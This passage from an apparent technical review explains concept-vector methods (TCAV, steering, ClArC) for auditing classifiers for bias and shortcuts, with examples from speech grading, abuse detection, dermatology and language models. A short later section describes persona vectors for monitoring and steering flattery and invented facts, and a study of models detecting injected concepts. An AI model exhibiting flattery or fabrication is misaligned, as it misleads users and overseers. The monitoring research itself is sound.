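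The conclusion about Whisper also needs some qualification, because "Dutch" has the same value as proficiency, 0.89, at its second layer. At that layer, the mark was as closely aligned with being Dutch as with speaking good English. The classifier accuracies were measured on the training speakers, so they are weak evidence at Whisper's first layer, which has more entries (2,048) than there were speakers. The 85 percent accuracy for sex may therefore overstate how well that layer encodes it, although a recording does carry the pitch of a voice.

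Dutch speakers had better English on average, so a vector that separates them from other speakers may point partly towards good English. Training the vector on Dutch and other speakers with matching marks would remove much of this overlap.

The audit also used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Concepts became easier to read from these lists, but most measured sensitivities moved closer to 1. For "Dutch" at BERT's second layer, *B* rose from 0.52 to 0.92. For level A2, it rose from 0.46 to 0.67, even though the grader has to respond to proficiency. This supports Labroo and colleagues' view that the autoencoder lost part of the signal instead of removing noise.

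They repeated the main analysis on a second collection of recordings and again found BERT more sensitive to proficiency at the later layer. Earlier work by Wei, Gales and Knill gives better evidence that such vectors can find a real bias, because they deliberately built a first-language bias into a simpler grader and then used the vectors to detect it.

### Classifiers of abusive language

Software that flags abusive comments can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of abuse. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier trained on 1.8 million online comments. Its developers had already tried to reduce its errors on comments that mention identities. The study was about procedural fairness, which is whether the process behind a decision treats groups alike, rather than whether the outcomes are equal.

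Nejadgholi and colleagues generated their examples by putting 100 adjectives at each of five levels, from very negative to very positive, into the sentence "They are …". They averaged the activations of 50 such sentences to get each vector. For the label "toxicity", the TCAV score over 1,000 random tweets was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and 0 for the rest. Since neutral adjectives in the same sentence pattern scored 0, the pattern did not cause the higher scores.

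They then replaced the word "they" with group names. With "gay people", "Black people" and "Muslims", scores stayed high even for very positive adjectives, so a sentence like "Black people are wonderful" would push a comment towards "toxic". With "disabled people", the classifier didn't respond even to very negative adjectives, so it could miss insults against them.

The study also added the text of the sentences with "they" to tweets. Very negative sentences raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.22 on average, while positive ones left it unchanged. The same test on sentences about each group would show how much mentioning the group changes the predicted probability, which the TCAV score can't measure.

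The TCAV score can also miss an effect. A mixture of very negative and very positive adjectives raised the probability by 0.11, almost as much as negative adjectives did (0.12), but its TCAV score was 0.01, compared with 0.47 for negative adjectives. Nejadgholi and colleagues see this as a strength, because the mixture isn't a coherent concept. But an auditor could also miss a real effect this way, because a varied set of examples for a social group could score near zero.

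A second study, *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2023), tested whether classifiers treat negative emotion as sufficient for abuse, flagging any text that contains it, whatever the context. Such a classifier would flag people's descriptions of discrimination against them. The researchers wrote abusive and harmless sentences with similar emotional words and tested three classifiers on them. They compared the classifiers' errors with the TCAV score and with a magnitude, the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the number of inputs.

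| Classifier and emotion | Error on test sentences, averaged over all thresholds | TCAV score | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, disgust | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Jigsaw, disgust | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| TweetEval, disgust | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Civil Comments, anger | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Jigsaw, anger | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval, anger | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the vectors give insights similar to those from the test sentences, without the work of writing them. The magnitude does single out TweetEval, but it is larger for Jigsaw than for Civil Comments on all four emotions tested, while the errors are higher for Civil Comments. For anger, Civil Comments did almost as badly as TweetEval despite a much smaller magnitude.

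Sufficiency concerns what happens whenever the concept is fully present. The test sentences measure this directly, while a derivative doesn't. Nejadgholi and colleagues themselves advise using the magnitude only to compare classifiers.

### Sensitivity and unequal error rates

Most fairness measures are based on outcomes. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) explains one of them, equalized odds, which requires a model to accept the same share of truly positive cases in every group and to wrongly accept the same share of truly negative cases in every group. Equality of opportunity includes only the first requirement.

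Sensitivity to an attribute and unequal error rates can each occur without the other. Suppose a college wants to admit qualified applicants using a test that understates the ability of group B by 3 points, perhaps because it isn't in their first language. In group A, two qualified applicants score 6 and 8, and two unqualified ones score 2 and 4. In group B, the two qualified applicants score 3 and 5, and the two unqualified ones score −1 and 1. A network's activation contains the test score *x* and a number *b*, which is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The network admits anyone with a positive logit.

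| Logit | Sensitivity to *b* alone | Qualified applicants admitted, A | Qualified applicants admitted, B | Unqualified applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* − 4.5 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | none |
| *x* + 3*b* − 4.5 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | none |

The first network does not use group membership, and it rejects a qualified applicant from group B. The second responds to group membership for every applicant, with a TCAV score of 1.0, and this makes its error rates equal across groups.

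In practice, a concept vector may not isolate *b*. The average activation is (5, 0) in group A and (2, 1) in group B, so the difference of means is (−3, 1). The first network's gradient is (1, 0), which gives a sensitivity of −3. The second network's gradient is (1, 3), which gives −3 + 3 = 0. The first network therefore looks biased and the second looks neutral, even though only the second uses the group.

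When the rest of the network is linear, the sensitivity along the difference of means (before rescaling it to length 1) equals the difference between the two groups' average logits. It then measures outcomes, and is closest to statistical parity, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) defines as equal rates of acceptance. Comparing applicants with the same test score would isolate *b*. Which of the two comparisons matters depends on whether it is fair to count the test score, and that can't be determined from a vector.

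Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, trained five classifiers to tell doctors from nurses, with different proportions of men and women in each class. For each network, they compared the gap in accuracy between men and women with the gap between the TCAV scores for "male" and "female". Both gaps are averages over the two classes, in percentage points.

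| Men to women among doctors, and women to men among nurses | Accuracy gap | TCAV gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 19.4 | 44.0 |
| 3 to 1 | 3.7 | 37.5 |
| 1 to 1 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 1 to 3 | 9.2 | 32.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 25.9 | 34.5 |

The balanced network had the smallest TCAV gap. Its accuracy gap is given as 2.0, but the published accuracies differ by 4.0. The second and last networks had similar TCAV gaps, even though the last network's accuracy gap was seven times as large. The scores can therefore show that gender plays some part, but not how much harm it does.

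These scores don't show which class the concept favours. In the network that had seen only male doctors and female nurses, "male" scored 100 percent for doctors and 98 percent for nurses. A prediction depends on the difference between the two logits, so if a step towards "male" raises both, it favours the class whose logit rises more. When comparing two classes, it makes more sense to compute the sensitivity of that difference.

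### Who is in the example pictures

Tong and Kagal downloaded 100 images for each gender concept and noticed only later that most of the people were white. When they tested classifiers of basketball and volleyball players, the gender concepts scored higher for volleyball. They attribute this to the vectors measuring race as well as gender. They also point out that any picture of a man may show other things, such as a white shirt or an office.

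The audit itself can be unfair if its examples underrepresent some groups. If nearly all the women in the pictures are white, the vector describes how white women differ from men, and a network that makes mistakes only about black women could pass the test. It would help to build separate vectors for women of different races and check that each one works on new examples from its own group.

Balancing the examples can also remove known confounds. In *Beyond Genre*, Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) studied whether music models associate singers' gender and language with genres. They used equal numbers of songs with and without the attribute within each genre, so that the "female vocals" concept would not partly represent pop. They acknowledge that jazz led by women may still differ from jazz led by men in timbre or arrangement. Their version of the score counts songs on the "female" side of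 the boundary and uses no gradient, so it measures whether a model encodes the attribute but not whether the model uses it.

Even a balanced set of pictures may define a different concept from the one an auditor intends. Someone has to decide who looks female or East Asian, and a photograph shows a person's appearance, not their identity. An auditor who reports that a network responds to "female" may have measured its response to hairstyles. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) split celebrity portraits into patches and found that no single direction captured gender. One of the directions it found responded to dark hair and another to the eyes, possibly because of make-up.

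Labels from software have a similar problem. Labroo and colleagues had no record of the speakers' gender for their second collection, so they inferred it with a voice classifier. The concept there is therefore whether that classifier labels a voice as female. Words also carry judgements, and Nejadgholi and colleagues note that "immigrants", "migrants" and "expats" have different connotations.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) concede in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* that their one-dimensional vectors for race and gender grossly oversimplify both. Without any categories, discrimination would be harder to detect, so a reasonable compromise is to describe the examples precisely, say who labelled them, and test visible cues such as make-up or headscarves separately.

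### Confirming a finding

An auditor who finds a high score should next change the attribute in the input, if possible. Cyberey and colleagues did this for language models that judged loan applications. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing the stated gender from male to female lowered the predicted probability of bad credit by only 0.7 percentage points, but moving the activations along a gender vector gave a difference of 5.1 points. They then replaced the stated gender with first names. The predicted probability was 4.3 points lower with names given only to girls than with names given only to boys, which supports the larger estimate.

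The two kinds of test don't always agree. When the same model decided whether to convict a defendant, shifting it toward "black" with a race vector built from dialect raised the conviction rate by 3.2 points, while describing the speaker as black instead of white lowered it by 14.4 points. Cyberey and colleagues consider the vectors more reliable, because a second vector built from different texts gave a similar result. But models may respond more cautiously when race is mentioned explicitly, in which case both results are real and apply to different situations.

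Another test is to disable the part of a network suspected of bias. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used concept vectors to find four components of an image model that seemed to carry gender bias. Disabling them reduced a measure of the bias from 0.381 to 0.362 without lowering accuracy. Disabling random components in the same layers did not have this effect, which makes the small reduction credible.

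These methods don't replace measuring outcomes for real people. Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023) used differential item functioning to look for gender and first-language bias in human and automated speaking scores. This method checks whether people of equal ability from different groups get different marks on the same question. It needs enough people from each group and a trustworthy measure of ability, and human marks may be biased.

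A score near one half doesn't show that a network is fair either, because it may only reflect an unstable vector, as with the income model whose score for "female" varied enough to support opposite conclusions. Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations computed after training can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair. Their formal argument concerns methods that use only inputs and outputs. TCAV also uses the network's internals, but it still covers only the attributes that someone thought to test.

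## Soundness: testing whether a model relies on the right evidence

A protected attribute is only one kind of evidence that a decision should not depend on. A network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, for example, should not depend on which hospital took the image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes one that relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the markers predicted the diagnosis without showing anything about the patient's lungs. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

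A model is sound if it bases its answers on evidence that an expert would accept. An auditor can test this by building concept vectors for the signs that experts use and for any suspected shortcuts. If the model is sound, its answers should depend on the signs and not on the shortcuts.

### Grading eye disease

Kim and colleagues tried this on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. Doctors grade an eye by signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment, and different signs matter at different grades.

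At level 4, the signs that doctors associate with that level had high TCAV scores, and a sign irrelevant to it had a low one. At level 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did another category of aneurysm more common at level 2. The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give the second category of aneurysm less importance at level 1.

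The score is consistent with the error but doesn't explain it, because the score concerns only the level 1 logit. As in the comparison of doctors and nurses, the explanation depends on which of the two logits the sign raises more. Suppose an eye has logits of 3.0 for level 1 and 3.2 for level 2, and the sign contributes 1.0 to the first and 1.5 to the second. Removing only its contribution to level 1 would lower that logit to 2.0 and make the overgrading worse.

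Whether evidence is sound can also depend on how the model is used. Laser scars indicate severe disease that a doctor has already found and treated. A network that relies on them may therefore do well on photographs from an eye hospital but badly on photographs of people who have never seen an eye doctor, the people a screening programme most needs to reach.

### A melanoma audit from start to finish

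Nicolson and colleagues audited a classifier of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in much more detail. They modelled the audit on a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues, which used concept vectors at a single layer of a similar classifier. The images from that study were not public, so Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the public ISIC 2019 collection. When given one melanoma and one lesion that was not melanoma, the network gave the melanoma a higher score 91 percent of the time.

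The concept examples came from another collection, in which experts had labelled 12 clinical concepts, marking features such as streaks and blood vessels as regular, irregular or absent. Irregular forms are a sign of melanoma. Nicolson and colleagues added labels for three possible shortcuts: rulers, dark borders, and dark corners left by a circular aperture. They used 70 images for each concept and trained 30 vectors, each with a different random set of negatives.

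Irregular signs scored high for melanoma, and the scores for many clinical concepts agreed across layers. The scores for the possible shortcuts were often not significant. From these scores alone, someone could have reported that the network works much as a dermatologist does.

But the vectors behind the clinical scores were poor, because their classifiers, with random images as negatives, were only 50 to 65 percent accurate on new images, when guessing would give 50 percent. The classifiers for the possible shortcuts reached 80 to 90 percent, which Nicolson and colleagues attribute to those concepts being simple. Another reason for the gap may be that random images of skin lesions often show the clinical signs. If 40 percent of the negatives showed a sign, even a perfect detector of that sign would be only 80 percent accurate, because it would count those negatives as positives.

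Nicolson and colleagues then used images that experts had marked "absent" as the negatives. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent, but the TCAV scores stayed much the same. Vectors that could barely detect a clinical sign had still given similar scores across layers, and those scores had matched medical expectations. So neither agreement between layers nor a plausible result shows that a vector detects its concept reliably.

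The new negatives also caused a problem. Regular and irregular blood vessels have opposite meanings, so their vectors should be less similar to each other than to the vectors for other concepts. Instead, the vector for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 to the one for irregular vessels, and zero or below to all the others. Other pairs of opposites often showed the same pattern, which disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the pattern arose because both concepts in a pair had the same negatives.

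If the vectors for regular and irregular vessels share negatives, both contain whatever distinguishes a lesion with visible vessels from one without. A high score for "irregular vessels" may then mean only that the network responds to vessels. Using regular vessels as the negatives for irregular ones would give a relative concept vector for the distinction a dermatologist cares about. An auditor could use this vector if it separated the two kinds of vessel on new images.

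Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could produce meaningful scores. The vectors trained with random negatives hardly detected the signs, and the others did not seem to represent the concepts they were named after. A similarity of 0.11 is weak evidence for the second point, but those vectors were only 60 to 75 percent accurate, so there was little reason to trust them anyway. The audit found fault only with the vectors, so the network may still use the clinical signs.

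The vectors for the possible shortcuts were good enough to interpret, but the results were also unclear. In the earlier layers, the vector for dark borders was largest at the top of the image, so dark borders may have been more common there in the examples. Nicolson and colleagues flipped the example images at random and retrained the vectors. This raised the accuracy for all three concepts and made the scores significant at more layers, although the map for dark borders hardly changed. With the retrained vectors, the network appeared sensitive to dark corners, but the scores varied widely between vectors.

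Rulers appeared to make a melanoma prediction more likely when measured at one layer and less likely when measured at a later layer. The classifiers at the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either result. Rulers are easy to add to a photograph, so editing the test images would give a more direct answer than training more vectors.

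### Removing a shortcut with its concept vector

Once an auditor has found a shortcut, the concept vector for that shortcut can help remove it. A family of methods called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) does this for a trained network. Delzer and Bender tested two of these methods.

Both methods compute the concept vector from images with and without the shortcut, all from the same class. If the classes were mixed, the vector would also capture real evidence for the class, just as the vector for "red" could pick up the direction of the bars. Removing the vector's direction would then also remove evidence the network should use.

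Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts an extra step after the chosen layer. It replaces each activation *a* with

*a* − [*v* · (*a* − *z*)] *v*,

where *v* is the concept vector, with length 1, and *z* is the average activation of the images without the shortcut. Every activation then extends equally far along *v*, so the later layers can't use differences in that direction.

How well this works depends on the vector. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how irregular a lesion is and one for the presence of a ruler. Images without rulers average (2, 0). One lesion gives (3, 0) when photographed without a ruler and (3, 5) with one.

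| Concept vector | Corrected activation without the ruler | Corrected activation with the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), accurate | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8), tilted | (2.64, −0.48) | (0.24, 1.32) |

With the accurate vector, the ruler no longer makes any difference, but with the tilted vector it still changes the second number. Correcting with the tilted vector also introduces an error that the original network did not make, because the ruler now makes the lesion look much more regular than it is. P-ClArC also applies the same correction to every class, although a shortcut for one class may be sound evidence for another.

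Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) instead retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the shortcut, like the penalty Pahde and colleagues used against timestamps. It adds *λS*² to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Here *S* is the concept sensitivity of a weighted sum of the class outputs, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. Setting a class's weight to zero excludes that class from the correction.

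An auditor can't check either correction by measuring sensitivity along the same vector again. P-ClArC cancels any step along *v*, so the sensitivity is zero for every image, even with the tilted vector, when the ruler still affects the prediction. RR-ClArC trains the model to have low sensitivity along *v*, whether or not the vector is accurate. The auditor has to test the model on images where the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

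### How well the corrections worked

Delzer and Bender ran such a test on five tasks, each with one known shortcut.

| Images | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial squares | Tell dark squares from bright ones | Brightness of the background |
| Celebrity portraits | Detect a smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
| Celebrity portraits | Detect blond hair | Gender |
| Tissue under a microscope | Detect breast cancer that has spread | Colour cast from the hospital |
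| Ovarian follicles | Tell growing follicles from primordial ones | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four datasets had two versions. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the correct answer in 98 percent of images. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was present in half of one class and 2 percent of the other. Each version had 800 training images, so a rare combination, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark, appeared only eight times. The follicle images kept their natural correlation.

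Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 on each of these nine datasets and then corrected it with the two ClArC methods and three others. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and shortcut. Group DRO trains the whole network, giving more weight to combinations with large errors. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation edits images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then picks out the images in which only the shortcut changed, and these become new training images.

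The table gives mean results over the nine datasets. The first column of figures is the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, and the second is the accuracy on the worst combination.

| Correction | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 22% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 69% | 36% |
| Group DRO | 71% | 48% |
| P-ClArC | 75% | 48% |
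| RR-ClArC | 79% | 61% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 84% | 63% |

Correction with concept vectors therefore helped, and RR-ClArC came close to the best method on the worst combination. Bender helped invent that best method, and the comparison gave it an advantage because its teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut. In practice, the teacher would be a human expert. The other methods had a different advantage because they received correct labels for which images contained the shortcut.

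The improvements varied widely. On the asymmetric squares, RR-ClArC raised the average accuracy from 68 to 92 percent. On the symmetric version of the gender shortcut, where the average accuracy started at 72.7 percent, both ClArC methods raised it by less than two points. Delzer and Bender consider gender the most complex shortcut because it combines features such as beards, eyebrows and make-up. Eight images may be too few to find a good direction for it. P-ClArC improved the network in all nine cases, but RR-ClArC failed on the asymmetric tissue images. P-ClArC usually included some further training, so repeating it with a random vector would show how much of its improvement comes from the concept direction.

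Choosing the settings was difficult because most of the validation sets (the images set aside for this purpose) contained only two examples of each rare combination. For blond hair in the asymmetric version, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied at the first layer, but best on the test images when applied at the sixth. For the follicles, the validation results led to the choice of a vector from a support vector machine, which gave 76.6 percent accuracy. The difference of means would have given 81.1 percent with the same settings.

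Someone also has to label which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which computes a saliency-type map for every image and groups images with similar maps. The labels were almost perfect for the squares but unusable for gender. With the follicle labels, RR-ClArC made the network worse, lowering its score from 72.5 to 68.8 percent. But Spectral Relevance Analysis also grouped images by features nobody had planned, such as a black bar on some tissue images and the background colour of portraits. It may be more useful for suggesting shortcuts to test than for labelling the images that contain them.

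### When the model may know more than the expert

An audit for soundness uses the expert's list of signs as the standard. This makes less sense when a network outperforms the expert, because an unfamiliar concept could be a discovery instead of a mistake. Kim and colleagues suggested that concept methods might help people improve their abilities by studying such networks.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including Been Kim and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in the network's activations at different stages of training. They found that it had learned to represent many of these concepts, although nobody had taught it any. Knowing which familiar concepts a network encodes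 gives an expert a starting point for studying the moves that those concepts don't explain.

A network that encodes a concept still may not use it to choose a move. Nicolson and colleagues also list the chess study among those that would have benefited from a check for entanglement. For instance, passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop, are more common late in the game, so a vector for "passed pawn" might partly represent having few pieces left on the board. An expert who misread such a vector could learn a false lesson. Chess players can test a new idea over many games, but a doctor who suspects that a network has found a new sign of disease needs a study of patients to rule out a shortcut.

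### How far medicine has adopted these methods

Concept methods are still uncommon in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 studies and found that researchers mainly use explanations for visualisation, such as heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced a model's output. It describes TCAV and other concept methods as underused because expert labels for concepts are expensive and pathologists often disagree about them.

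Preparing examples can be just as laborious in other fields. In *Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) applied TCAV to networks that analyse electrical recordings of the brain, including one that detects seizures. Some of their concepts combined a brain region with a frequency of activity, such as alpha waves in the premotor cortex. To find suitable examples, they used automatic criteria to discard about 90 percent of a large hospital collection and checked part of the rest by hand. This left 200 recordings, totalling about 70 hours.

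TCAV is also better suited to auditing a model before a hospital adopts it than to supporting individual diagnoses. Its score describes a whole class of images, while a pathologist usually has to decide about one patient.

Innani and colleagues say that neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor the European CE marking rules specify how much evidence about a model's reasoning is enough. They propose stricter requirements for riskier uses. A heatmap might be enough for software that pre-screens slides, while high-risk uses would need several kinds of explanation, as well as tests at more than one hospital.

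Experts disagree about whether explanations should be compulsory. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, that considered accurate reference labels, performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers but only recommended explainability. Regulators have already approved cancer-detection tools such as Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen. Trials at many hospitals can expose a shortcut even if nobody has identified it, provided that the shortcut is absent or behaves differently at some of the hospitals. A concept audit is most useful before such trials, when a developer has images from only one or two hospitals and a doctor can say what the model should look for.

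Innani and colleagues recommend TCAV for explaining a model's decisions in clinical terms. They advise checking that the concept matches expert annotations and behaves consistently across hospitals. They also advise running separate tests that alter the image to establish what influences the prediction. Only a few of the pathology studies they reviewed had done all three.

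## Concept directions in language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a logit for every token that could come next. Concept vectors work much as they do in image networks, and the audits of abusive-language classifiers used vectors built from short sentences. In a chatbot, the concept is often a property of the model's own answers, such as flattery. The positive examples are then prompts or answers that show the concept, and the negative examples are neutral ones. The vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets at one layer.

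Another model can write the examples cheaply. For *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers incorporating each concept, at less than $0.00006 per answer. The 72 negative examples were ordinary answers from the model under study. Because different models wrote the two sets, a difference of means will include any difference in their writing styles. Every concept also had the same negatives, so the vectors could share this unwanted component and look alike even when the concepts were unrelated, as seems to have happened in the melanoma audit.

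*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) computes a concept vector from a single word, such as "Jupiter", by taking the word's activation and subtracting the average activation of 100 other words, including "gondola" and "knowledge". The researchers chose single words over pairs like "I talk about weddings" and "I don't talk about weddings" to keep quirks of the wording out of the vector. Their model, Gemma 3, also accepts images, so they could generate a picture whose activation pointed along each vector. GPT-5 recognised more than half of the pictures generated from first-layer vectors for animal words when told that they showed animals. Kim and colleagues had also checked their vectors with generated patterns, but judged the results themselves.

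The choice of examples still matters. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) analyses how the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved a small model's mathematics. Astra used short artificial texts with and without repetition to build a direction for "looping", the small model's habit of repeating itself. It then used this direction to shift the model's activations. The direction built from artificial texts worked substantially better than one built from the small model's real answers, possibly because real answers that loop differ from other answers in more ways than repetition.

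### Which tokens to read

A text has a separate activation for every token, so researchers must choose which ones to use. In most chatbots, a token's activation can depend only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text. But information takes several layers to reach the last token. Wybitul and colleagues were interested in early layers, so they used the activations for the tokens of "Jupiter" itself.

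Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared these choices in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. They scored each token by the dot product of its activation with the concept vector, then used the scores to decide whether a photograph or text contained the concept. (The model splits photographs into tokens too.) The table shows F1 scores for a Llama model with vectors from linear classifiers. F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed concepts and false alarms.

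| Data | Random token | Last token | Average of all tokens | Summary of the whole input | Strongest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (COCO) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Argumentative essays (PERSUADE) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Texts expressing emotions (GoEmotions) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The strongest token did best in all three cases, while the last token did about as badly as a random one. Most tokens that belong to a concept score no higher than tokens that don't. Detection generally worked best with a threshold so high that only the top 5 to 10 percent of the concept's tokens passed. Goldberg and colleagues call these tokens SuperActivators.

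They trace the pattern to attention, the step in which each token takes in information from the others. In their simplified model, a token's new score is its old score *s*ᵢ plus a weighted average of all the scores, where the weight on token *j* is proportional to exp(*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ) (with two constants set to 1). If one token out of 100 has a score of 2, another has a score of 1 and the rest are at 0, the scores after one step are 2.73, 1.16 and 0.03. The strongest token's lead over the second grows by 57 percent, while the second token's lead over the rest grows by 13 percent.

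With concept vectors, averaging over a long answer can dilute a concept that appears in one sentence. Taking the maximum avoids this but requires labelled examples to set the threshold.

Reading the last token makes more sense when the goal is to predict what a model is about to do. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, did this in *Persona vectors* (2025), which used concept directions to monitor and control traits such as flattery and inventing facts. They computed each vector from answers that showed the trait and answers that didn't. Before the model replied, they measured how far the activation at the last token of the prompt lay along the vector. They also found that when further training changed a model's character, the change correlated strongly with a shift along the matching vector. Goldberg and colleagues cite this work as an example of last-token scoring,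 which did poorly in their own test. But that test concerned concepts already present somewhere in an input, so the result may not apply to predicting what a model will do.

A persona reading still shows only what the model encodes. The reading for "evil" may rise when a user asks for a villain's speech, even though the model is only writing fiction.

### Adding the vector and watching the output

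TCAV takes the derivative of one class's logit. A chatbot has no class for flattery, which can appear in thousands of different words, several sentences into an answer. Researchers therefore usually change the activation *a* to

*a* + *αv*,

where *v* is the concept vector and *α* is the strength of the push, and let the model write. This is called steering. It resembles Robust CAV, which also takes a finite step, but the result is a whole text instead of a change in one probability.

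The text shows whether the push is strong enough to change what the model writes and whether the effect lasts. A derivative for the next token can't show either. The text also shows side effects. In AxBench, stronger pushes always made the answers follow the user's instructions less well. In the earlier layers tested, increasing the strength past a certain point also made the concept less present in the answers.

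As with Robust CAV, too large a push can produce unrealistic activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives evidence that models can sometimes detect this. The study told Gemma3-27B that a concept might have been added to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. In the main set-up, the model never reported a concept when none had been added. For 242 of 500 concepts, it reported one in at least 32 percent of trials. For 23 percent of the pairs drawn from these 242 concepts, it detected both a push from the first concept towards the second and the opposite push. Steering may therefore change a model's behaviour partly because it disturbs the activations, whatever the direction of the push. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the change is due to the disturbance alone.

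Adding even a small vector along a direction can't show that the model normally uses that direction. Suppose one entry of the activation is zero for all ordinary text, but the later layers would raise the logit for "bridge" if it were positive. Adding a vector along that entry makes the model write about bridges, although the entry has never affected an answer. TCAV's derivative would be misleading for the same reason. To test whether the model uses a direction, a researcher can remove it from the activations of ordinary text and check whether the answers change.

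### Detecting a concept and steering with it

AxBench is the largest comparison of these methods on the same tasks. Wu and colleagues tested two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The detection task was to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it, including difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

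For steering, a language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 on the presence of the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept using half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
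|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

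The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered the model more than twice as well. This fits the earlier finding that a classifier's weights can separate two sets of examples while pointing in a different direction from the concept's own effect. Neither method steered nearly as well as asking for the concept in the prompt. This matters less to an auditor than to someone who wants to control the model, because a successful prompt doesn't reveal how the model represents the concept.

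A method that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, had a detection score of 0.914. Many of these concepts are evidently easy to recognise from vocabulary, so the vectors' high detection scores are little evidence of whether they would detect something subtle like deception.

The low scores for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect how features were chosen, since the features come without names and the automatic descriptions used to find the right one are often shallow. Choosing features with labelled examples instead raised the detection score to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) developed a better supervised method for selecting and labelling features, which let sparse autoencoders steer almost as well as LoRA. This suggests that AxBench underestimated the features themselves, but the result depends on supervision,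 and the main attraction of sparse autoencoders was that they needed no labelled examples.

### When a readable direction changes the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer an explanation for the gap between detection and steering. They measure a concept by the total probability of the next tokens that express it, and ask how fast this total changes as the activation moves along a vector. The question is the same as TCAV's, with this probability in place of a class logit. They show that the rate is a product of three factors:

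- Capacity is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. If it raises every logit equally, the probabilities stay the same.
- Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept already is. If its tokens have a total probability of *q*, responsiveness is √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 0.5 when *q* is one half and about 0.1 when *q* is 1 percent.
- Alignment is the correlation between the push's effect on the logits and membership of the concept. It is negative if the push mainly favours other tokens.

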